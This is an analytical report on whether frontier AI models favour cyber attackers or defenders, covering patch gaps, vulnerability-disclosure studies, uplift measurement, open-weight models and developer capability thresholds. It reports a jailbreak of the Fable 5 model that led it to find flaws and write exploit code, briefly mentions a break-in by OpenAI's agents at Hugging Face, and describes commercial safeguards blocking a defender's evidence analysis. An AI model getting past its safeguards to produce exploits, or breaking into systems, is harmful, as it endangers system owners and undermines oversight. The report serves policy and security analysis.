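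Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them properly. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that a repair can stop the original exploit and still fail against a later attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the fixes they offer to overworked maintainers. Offering such a fix cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automatic checks caught only around 62%, so AI-written fixes from strangers still need careful review. The best reply to these concerns is that models have become much better at repair, as the CWE-bench results showed, and that vendors can deliver fixes faster. Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

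Checking code before release would avoid the patch gap, because no user would have the flawed version. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, and compare language models to fuzzers. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for protecting open-source software. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly finds that AI has historically benefited defenders, though it warns that more autonomous models could shift the advantage to attackers. Greater autonomy also makes the comparison with fuzzers imperfect, because a fuzzer produces a crash that a skilled person then has to turn into an exploit, whereas the strongest models can do both.

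Developers also have to check code with the models available when they release it, while attackers can search the same code later with newer models. Developers can search again too, but then users have to install another update. Two ways to reduce this problem are programming languages that prevent memory errors and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* notes that the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took tens of person-years, and that changes to a program can require new proofs. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs take, but a proof can't protect against a mistake in the specification.

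### The case for attackers

The best-known argument that attackers gain more is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Lohn lists the opposite argument, that an attacker usually has to get past several defences and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. For instance, an exploit for a browser's JavaScript engine normally leaves the attacker inside a sandbox. This protection is weaker than it used to be because models can combine flaws. Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that used four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

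AI also makes it easier to repeat a failed attack. Suppose an attack must get past four defences and has a 50% chance at each, so it succeeds about 6% of the time. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%. But Lohn notes that every attempt also gives defenders a chance to discover the attacker. If defenders detect one failed attempt in ten and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 40%, however many attempts the attacker is prepared to make. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is watching the network, and many small organisations have nobody to do that.

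*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* adds that attackers can make better use of unreliable tools. A failed exploit usually does them little harm, but a faulty AI-written patch could take a hospital's records offline. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this claim in contests where AI agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own. The difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant when a defence counted only if the service kept running. This is some evidence that attackers have no automatic advantage, although it does not prove that the sides were equal. The contests also left out the slowest part of real defence, getting a fix onto other people's machines.

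Attackers have two further advantages with known flaws. Published fixes reveal what was wrong, and some machines never receive the fixes. Older exploits already work on machines that have gone years without updates, but AI could still put those machines at greater risk. Murphy and Stone argue that they have been fairly safe because attackers were short of skilled people, not targets. Many companies spend little on security because they don't expect anyone to bother attacking them. If AI makes each attack cheaper, those companies become worth attacking, even with an old exploit.

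### Known flaws: updating 1,000 machines

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines with a flaw whose fix came out on day 0, and it updates them at a steady rate until all are done. We can measure the exposure in machine-days, where one vulnerable machine that attackers could exploit for one day counts as one. If updating takes T days and attackers have an exploit on day d, then

exposure = 1,000 × (T − d)² / (2 × T)

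provided that d is less than T. Otherwise the exposure is zero, because the organisation has finished updating.

| Time to update all machines | Exposure if an exploit is ready on day 30 | Exposure if an exploit is ready on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0 | about 4,500 machine-days |
| 60 days | 7,500 machine-days | about 29,000 machine-days |

The 11 days match when Microsoft's managed update service forces a restart. In 2020, 30 days was a reasonable guess for how long it took to develop an exploit, but the 2026 tests on Firefox and Windows produced some exploits within hours of starting to work from a patch.

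A faster exploit hurts both organisations. The slow one gains about 21,500 machine-days of exposure, and the fast one, which was fully protected before, gains 4,500. To bring its exposure back down to 7,500, the slow organisation would have to finish updating in about 17 days instead of 60.

Even 11 days may be too slow against an automated attack. An attacker who could reach every machine on day 1 would find 909 still vulnerable at the fast organisation and 983 at the slow one. Against such an attack, the order of updates matters more than the total time, so an organisation should start with the machines that outsiders can reach.

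The example also assumes that every machine eventually gets the fix. If the fast organisation never updates 50 of its machines, those 50 accumulate as much exposure in about three months as the other 950 do during the whole update. Xiao and colleagues say that N-days have historically done most harm to systems like these, including industrial controls, medical devices and household gadgets. Some run on fixed maintenance schedules, and others depend on a manufacturer for every update.

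For known flaws, attackers have probably gained more than defenders so far. AI has shortened the work of writing an exploit from weeks to hours, but the installation of updates has not sped up comparably. Machine-days measure opportunity rather than harm, however, and attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws. Writing the exploit is also only one step of an attack, and Lohn notes that one slow step can keep a whole campaign slow.

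### Novel flaws: from finding to installed fix

Attackers have no patch to study when a flaw is novel, so defenders have a better chance of acting first. But to protect a user, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it, report it, write and test a fix, and release it, and then the user has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Speeding up one of the defensive steps helps only until another becomes the bottleneck.

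If a project receives 30 valid reports a month and can fix 20, its backlog grows by 10 a month. If a better AI model triples the number of reports to 90 and the project still fixes 20, the backlog grows by 70 a month. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models such queues in more detail and concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, and in its model, the longer a flaw stays open, the more attackers can start using it. These conclusions depend on the models' assumptions, so they are more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting whether attackers or defenders gain more.

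A flaw in the maintainers' backlog of unfixed reports is no more dangerous to users than an unreported one, as long as the report stays secret. The danger grows if a rumour gets out or a disclosure deadline passes, and both Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines.

In open-source software, the slowest step is now usually the human work between discovery and release. By November, Anthropic's models had produced far more candidate vulnerabilities than its reviewers had checked, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received. Large companies seem to be doing better. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American members of Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models, over the six months before and after the April launch.

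The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew about two and a half times. Flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about four per firm per month to 32, which is good evidence that the model was finding flaws. The size of the effect is less certain, because the increase was only about 40% when Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison, in data that ended in May. Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that their practice had changed around the launch.

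Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by an outside programme, the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that the vendors had fixed and disclosed, so they can't show how many are still waiting to be fixed and disclosed. Mosk's estimate comes to about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in the first month would take nearly two years. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 include other partners' finds and many fixes never get a CVE number, but it suggests that the large companies have a backlog too.

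It is harder to tell whether this work has stopped any attacks. The share of the Glasswing firms' new flaws that attackers exploited within three months fell by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across the 13 firms. The share fell because the firms were publishing many more flaws that nobody was attacking.

Mosk's abstract concludes that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true, but attackers might never have found those flaws. If the programme had already taken zero-days away from attackers, the number of exploited zero-days should have fallen, and it did not. Mosk acknowledges this, and adds that attackers had already developed most of the zero-days used in the period before the programme launched. Only about four zero-days are exploited a month, so even a large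 fall would be hard to detect. The study is strong evidence that a better model finds more flaws, but it is weak evidence so far about whether users are safer, partly because it doesn't track when users installed the fixes.

### The transition and the long run

Many writers expect attackers to gain first and defenders later. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of a "critical window of risk" while old software remains in use. Carlini and colleagues say the transition may be "tumultuous". *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* predicts the same order, because attackers can use a new model immediately, while defenders need time to deploy fixes and rebuild systems.

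The transition is dangerous mainly because software has accumulated flaws over decades. Developers wrote it without these models, so a new model can find many old flaws at once. Defenders who get the model first can start fixing those flaws, but the benefit depends on how long their head start lasts. In April 2026, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, so foreign adversaries might match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. A model can find an enormous number of flaws in seven months, but that was not enough time for open-source maintainers to fix most of the ones Anthropic reported, many of which reached them late in that period.

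The argument that defenders gain more in the long run is stronger for novel flaws than for known ones. Removing a flaw from a program permanently denies it to every attacker, but each new fix opens another patch gap. Checking software before release would help with both, because fewer flaws in released software would mean fewer patches for attackers to study. But long-run arguments assume that people eventually replace or repair old software. The makers of some old equipment have gone out of business, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that critical systems can go unpatched for years or decades. For the owners of those systems, the transition could last as long as the equipment stays in use.

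### Hospitals, small firms and volunteer projects

Defenders could gain on average while some of them become much worse off. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five scales at which to judge the balance, from a single system to the whole internet. For example, a bank might become much harder to attack while criminals gain overall by attacking dental practices.

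Murphy and Stone argue that most theories of the offence-defence balance overlook "trailing-edge" organisations, which invest little in security. Those theories are about what a defender could achieve by spending more, but these organisations may not spend more until after an attack. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The share that actually installs updates within two weeks could be lower, since some businesses may not follow their policy.

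Operators of industrial systems are even slower to patch. In a 2024 survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of 150 organisations installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about interrupting operations. A hospital or water utility can't always switch off a machine to update it. Better AI advice might solve the shortage of expertise, but it wouldn't make the downtime acceptable.

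Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations. Lohn argues that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could set up its defences as well as the largest companies do, and small ones might become harder targets because they have fewer systems to protect. This is plausible for a small firm whose software updates itself and whose main weakness is poor configuration, but less so for the organisations that deSouza describes, which track flaws in spreadsheets and overlook some of their most important servers. They would first have to find out what machines they own and decide who is responsible for each one. AI can help with the inventory, but a manager still has to approve the work and pay for it.

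Large organisations that face state attackers may see less change in either direction. An article in Lawfare argues that AI has the least effect in these cases, partly because big networks produce more data for defensive models to analyse. Its evidence ends in early 2025, before models could write exploits for current browsers, so the argument may need revision. But it fits with earlier research on the Stuxnet operation against Iran. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) concluded from that case that an organisation's skills strongly influence the balance.

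Volunteer projects face a different problem because they supply fixes for everyone else. IAPS notes that most of the launch partners that shared Glasswing's $100 million in credits were large commercial firms, while Anthropic gave open-source security organisations $4 million. The program also appeared to leave out the main makers of industrial control equipment, although Anthropic hasn't named all the later participants.

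Some help may reach smaller vendors indirectly. Mosk tracked outside researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws in other people's code. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, but about 2.5 times as many as before in other companies' products. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, but the shift suggests that researchers moved to code where they faced less competition from Mythos Preview. This helps the other vendors if they can fix what the researchers find, but a vendor with one overworked security engineer may only get a longer backlog of unfixed flaws.

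### Observations that would favour each side

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers can measure. The table lists the most useful measurements and what each would show.

| Measurement | Would favour defenders | Would favour attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat searches of the same code | Stronger models find few new serious flaws | Each new model finds many more |
| Unfixed reports | The backlog shrinks while searches continue | The backlog grows, or deadlines expire before fixes are ready |
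| Time to update | Most exposed machines get fixes before exploits appear | Exploits appear in hours while updates take weeks |
| Exploited zero-days | They become rarer in software that defenders have searched | They become more common there |
| Break-ins at small organisations | They fall as AI security tools spread | They rise as attacks become cheaper |

Several of these measurements currently favour attackers. Updates still take much longer than the fastest exploits, and many flaws reported in open-source software remain unfixed. Results from repeat searches are harder to interpret. Researchers keep finding flaws in curl after several AI searches, but most are of low severity. This could mean that the serious ones are running out, or that curl was unusually well written to begin with.

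The most informative evidence in 2027 may be how the number of exploited zero-days at the Glasswing firms compares with the number at similar firms that had no early access. A fall only at the Glasswing firms would suggest that defenders are removing flaws attackers could have used, while a fall everywhere could have some other cause. Researchers would also have to allow for late detection, because attackers with better tools may stay hidden for longer, and the count would then fall at first even if attacks had risen.

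## What a model adds to tools already available

A new model helps an attacker or a defender only if it lets them do something their other tools don't. This added capability is usually called uplift. The amount of uplift depends on what the other tools are and who is using them, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether the same output is alarming.

Suppose a new model takes ten minutes and $2 to find the missing check in the hypothetical photo viewer and create a picture that crashes it. The table uses invented figures to show what the user might have done without the model.

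| Alternative | Result without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Nothing, because nobody has published the flaw | The whole discovery |
| Fuzzer | The same crash overnight, for someone who can set it up | A few hours, and the skill |
| Open-weight model | The same crash in 20 minutes for 10 cents | Almost nothing |
| Hired expert | The same crash in two days for $3,000 | Time and money |

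If a flaw is already public, a search engine might turn up a finished exploit, and a new model would add little to that. Uplift is therefore often smaller for known flaws than for novel ones. The main exception is the first few days after a fix, when nobody has published an exploit yet.

How much a model adds also depends on the user's skill. A novice who can't set up a fuzzer gains a lot from a model that finds simple flaws, while a professional saves an hour. For an exploit against a current browser, the professional may gain more than the novice, because the model saves weeks of work and the professional knows how to use the result.

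The best way to measure uplift would be to give some people the new model and others only the existing tools, and to test novices and experts separately. The evidence below comes from models working alone and from individual cases, so it supports only rough estimates.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

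Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, and then to the treasury secretary. Jassy stressed that the concern applied to every developer's most advanced models. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either version to foreign nationals without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both versions offline for everyone.

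Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the flaws were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said the bypasses reported so far gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

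If that is right, an attacker with access to those models would have gained nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report. But the flaws were already known, and the weaker models' training data may have included descriptions of them, so the test is weak evidence of how the models compare on novel flaws. Anthropic also didn't name the flaws or say how many attempts each model had, which makes its result hard for outsiders to check.

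Anthropic had a strong interest in finding no uplift. The controls had removed its newest products from sale when it had filed to list its shares and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. In April, Anthropic had stressed how far Mythos Preview surpassed other models. The two claims can both be true, because a bypass may expose only a small part of what a model can do, but the comparison would be more convincing if someone outside the company repeated it.

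The government has not made a detailed technical case in public. Anthropic says the official letter gave no specifics. Herrera and Nolan report that officials heard the argument about other models but still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes a fear that these abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them".

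Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after the company's chief executive refused. A senior official gave a similar account in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), but a source close to the company disputed it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing a bypass was possible. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

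Some of the government's concerns went beyond Amazon's report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a worry that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. An official with these worries would care less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what someone might obtain with a better bypass. Anthropic's comparison could be correct and still not address that concern, because it covers only the outputs that Amazon obtained.

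An attacker who found a way to broadly bypass Fable 5's safeguards would gain much more than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic says that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US and UK governments, had found no such method, and that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. But Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a broad bypass for some model.

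The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government more access to future models before release. So lifting the controls doesn't show that officials accepted the comparison with weaker models.

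When the new filter blocks a request, the answer comes instead from Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws. The user may get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. On Anthropic's account, the filter removed little uplift because the model had provided little to begin with.

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

AISLE had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview in April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models, many of them open-weight, the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased at the launch. All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One small open model worked out the whole problem and another came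 close, but a third labeled the code robust.

The obvious objection is that Fort gave the small models the faulty function, often with a hint, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an entire operating system. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the small models' task to finding a needle in a single straw instead of a haystack.

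After a reader reported that one of the models still flagged a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran a follow-up test of the models on both the original and repaired versions. The table covers the six models with three runs on each version.

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
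| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. The detections weren't guesses, since the models described the right mistake in the original code and mostly got its size right. But if a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the rest, it would raise about 6,670 alarms, only one in 667 of them real. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the ten real flaws.

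Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models could do in a search without help, but replies that a good system narrows down the code before a model examines it and filters out false alarms afterwards. Fort also argues that people can run cheap models on all the code but have to guess where to use an expensive one. But building such a system takes expertise, so the fair comparison is between Mythos Preview and a small model plus that system. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model.

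AISLE's record is better evidence than the test. The company counts more than 180 confirmed CVE entries in over 30 projects, and says it got its best results with models from developers other than Anthropic. A specialist team didn't need Mythos to find novel flaws, but this doesn't show that a small model is enough for someone without such a team. The newsletter Resilient Cyber goes too far when it infers from AISLE's work that finding flaws at scale no longer depends on access to the most advanced models.

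Fort's claim is also mainly about finding flaws. None of the small models came up with the most inventive step in Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit, though several proposed alternatives that nobody has tested. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them on writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview probably helped an expert team that already had a good search system modestly with finding flaws and much more with exploiting them.

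### Forescout's imitation novices

The security company Forescout tested whether models could help an inexperienced attacker. In 2025 it tried 50 models, and 55% failed at basic searches for flaws while 93% failed to produce an exploit. In 2026 it tested eight newer models as agents, using prompts like those a novice would write. All eight found the flaws in two short exercises, four wrote a simple exploit, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also wrote a harder one.

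The improvement is real, but the percentages overstate it. Forescout chose the 2026 models from among the best available, whereas the 2025 group included many weak ones. The newer models could also run commands themselves, while a researcher had to carry out the older models' instructions.

The results were much worse on real software. Forescout gave each model five attempts to find a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. Of the 40 attempts, five succeeded, 28 ended in false alarms, and seven found no qualifying flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times and the free Kimi K2.5 never did, although Opus had no advantage over Kimi on the exercises.

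One of the flaws Opus 4.6 found was new, and Forescout's own experts had missed it in an earlier review. The company found three more with specialised agent software. In one search, that software raised 72 alerts, two of which proved to be real flaws after further checks. A novice using a single prompt might have found a new flaw in OpenNDS, but would have been much more likely to get a convincing false alarm. Forescout's claim that these models are "accessible to inexperienced attackers" is plausible, but security researchers set up the tests and judged the answers.

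### A reporter's first flaw

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes using two free AI models to look for a flaw in an add-on for WordPress websites. Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, had found, tested and reported one after six hours. It was in WPIDE, a file manager and code editor with more than 40,000 active installations. An outside company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it now has a CVE number. The flaw, which CyberScoop calls critical, could let an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make unwanted changes to the site.

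The models probably helped Otto far more than a search engine would have. One of them suggested what kind of software to examine and explained terms that Otto had never heard of. An experienced tester would have gained much less, because this is a familiar kind of flaw and most WordPress vulnerabilities are in add-ons. Otto avoided harder targets such as Linux.

This is a single case, and a reporter who found nothing after six hours might not have written about it. Otto also knew the security industry well enough to choose a worthwhile target and report the flaw properly. Using the flaw against a real website would have taken further work. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as luck alone, since an outside company confirmed the flaw and the models were free. If even one novice in 20 could do the same, far more people would be able to find simple flaws than there are trained testers.

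### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

A government that restricts one company's model also has to consider the models people can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release it for download later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

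On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 didn't run its own code for any of the 41 V8 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. The institutes also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds results for two Claude models that Resilient Cyber reports.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
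|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June 2026) | 11 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | 17 |
| Most capable US models in the July comparison | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. It completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result shows at most an ability to attack small, poorly defended organisations.

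The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off. The public versions have filters, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Despite its lower scores, Kimi K3 may therefore offer real uplift to an attacker who can't get past the American filters.

Defenders can face the same choice. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the evidence. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a weaker model but more useful for this task, which it ran on its own machines.

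A model can also provide uplift by being cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost 28 cents. Someone with a fixed budget could attempt about 45 times as many such tasks with the DeepSeek model. Johnson (2026) reports growing concern among researchers about these cheaper models in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*.

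AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3 and different tests. The estimates are too close, and their methods too different, to show whether the gap is still narrowing.

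The gap varies by task. GLM-5.3's developer reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at reproducing known flaws on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Safeguards may have lowered the American models' scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October, GLM-5.3 had also written working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Four months earlier, Xiao and colleagues had tested Mythos Preview on Firefox's JavaScript engine alone.

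### When the comparison point moves

Most assessments compare a new model with the models already available. Each comparison can show little change even when the total change is very large. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If a new model came out every two months and followed that trend, each could complete tasks about 34% longer than the last. An assessor who raised a concern only when the length doubled from one release to the next would never raise one, even though after a year the models could complete tasks nearly six times as long.

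How much an individual release adds also depends on which model it is compared with. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Resilient Cyber. GPT-5.5 scored less than three percentage points above Mythos Preview but 19 above GPT-5.4. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, most attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.4 was the more relevant comparison. By June, GPT-5.5 had become part of the baseline, and Anthropic cited it as evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added nothing.

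Anthropic's reasoning was sound within its limits, but any developer can use the same argument. Each release adds to the tools already available, so the next one looks less significant, even if nobody exaggerates. Open-weight models have a similar effect, because within months they may match abilities that a company has kept restricted. Aspen Digital argues that restricting the most advanced models may therefore become less effective over time. That may be true, but a hospital is in more danger when everyone has an ability than when only a few companies do, even though each new model adds less.

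Assessors could reduce the problem by making two comparisons. Comparing a model with the best tools available today helps show whether withholding it would prevent harm. Comparing it with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, shows how much attackers and defenders have gained in total since then, which matters more for deciding how fast organisations need to install updates. For the second comparison, testers need to keep running old tests while adding harder ones.

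Some advances are sudden. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A comparison with the previous model would have easily revealed this change.

Timing also complicates the comparison. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become available for download in April. Lambert had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

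The argument doesn't account for the months Glasswing's partners spent finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview before people could download GLM-5.3. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work began, so it would probably have helped them more than GLM-5.3 did.

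## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

Developers can partly avoid the problem of a moving comparison point by deciding in advance what a model would have to do before they treat it as dangerous. Most large AI companies have published frameworks that define these capability thresholds and describe what happens when a model reaches one. Each definition is a sentence or two long, so a model that could do serious harm may fall short of a threshold because of a single word.

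### From test results to a level

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) compares several ways to set a threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company could use the computing power that went into a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could use the probability and size of the harm, which are what people care about but are very hard to estimate reliably. It could also describe a specific bad outcome, such as a model taking over a company's network. Most members instead describe what the model can do, as a compromise between what matters and what they can measure.

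No single test can show whether a model has reached a level. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Members broadly agree that two abilities should count: enabling people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing a whole attack without human help. Nearly all members also treat discovering zero-days as a major step beyond exploiting known flaws.

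The table paraphrases some of the members' cyber levels. The Amazon, Meta and Microsoft entries date from January 2026.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems by itself, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
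| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft, High | Give attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days |
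| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or help experts develop new strategies against hardened targets |

The same level name can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft gives zero-day exploit chains as an example of High, while OpenAI mentions zero-days only under Critical. A report that a model is "High" therefore means little unless it names the company whose scale it uses.

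The companies also measure different things. Google, Amazon and Microsoft measure how much a model helps a person, so they need to know what that person could do without it. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do alone. If someone released a free model with the same abilities, a Critical OpenAI model would still be Critical, even though withholding it would prevent less harm.

The Forum also finds gaps in the frameworks. Several depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful" that have no agreed definition. Most focus on unskilled attackers and contain little about state-backed groups, which may be able to do the most damage. There is also no settled way to compare a model that helps thousands of novices a little with one that helps a single group carry out a very large attack.

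### The conditions in OpenAI's Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them without human help, at "all severity levels" and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The zero-day route has five conditions. One is that the vulnerabilities are novel, which excludes a model that can only turn patches into exploits, however fast. Another is that the exploits work, so a crash alone wouldn't count.

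"All severity levels" is the least clear condition. It probably means that the model must be able to exploit even the worst flaws. Read literally, it would also exclude a model that exploited only severe flaws and never minor ones, which would make no sense as a safety rule.

The requirement for "many hardened" systems excludes a model that made one lucky find or succeeds only against neglected software. OpenAI gives no number for "many". "Hardened" is also open to interpretation, since the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

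The requirement that a model work without human help would exclude results like those of SLYP, the agent that found 39 zero-days in Windows after its developers told it what class of flaw to look for. Someone still has to choose a target and start the model, so the requirement presumably refers to help with the technical work.

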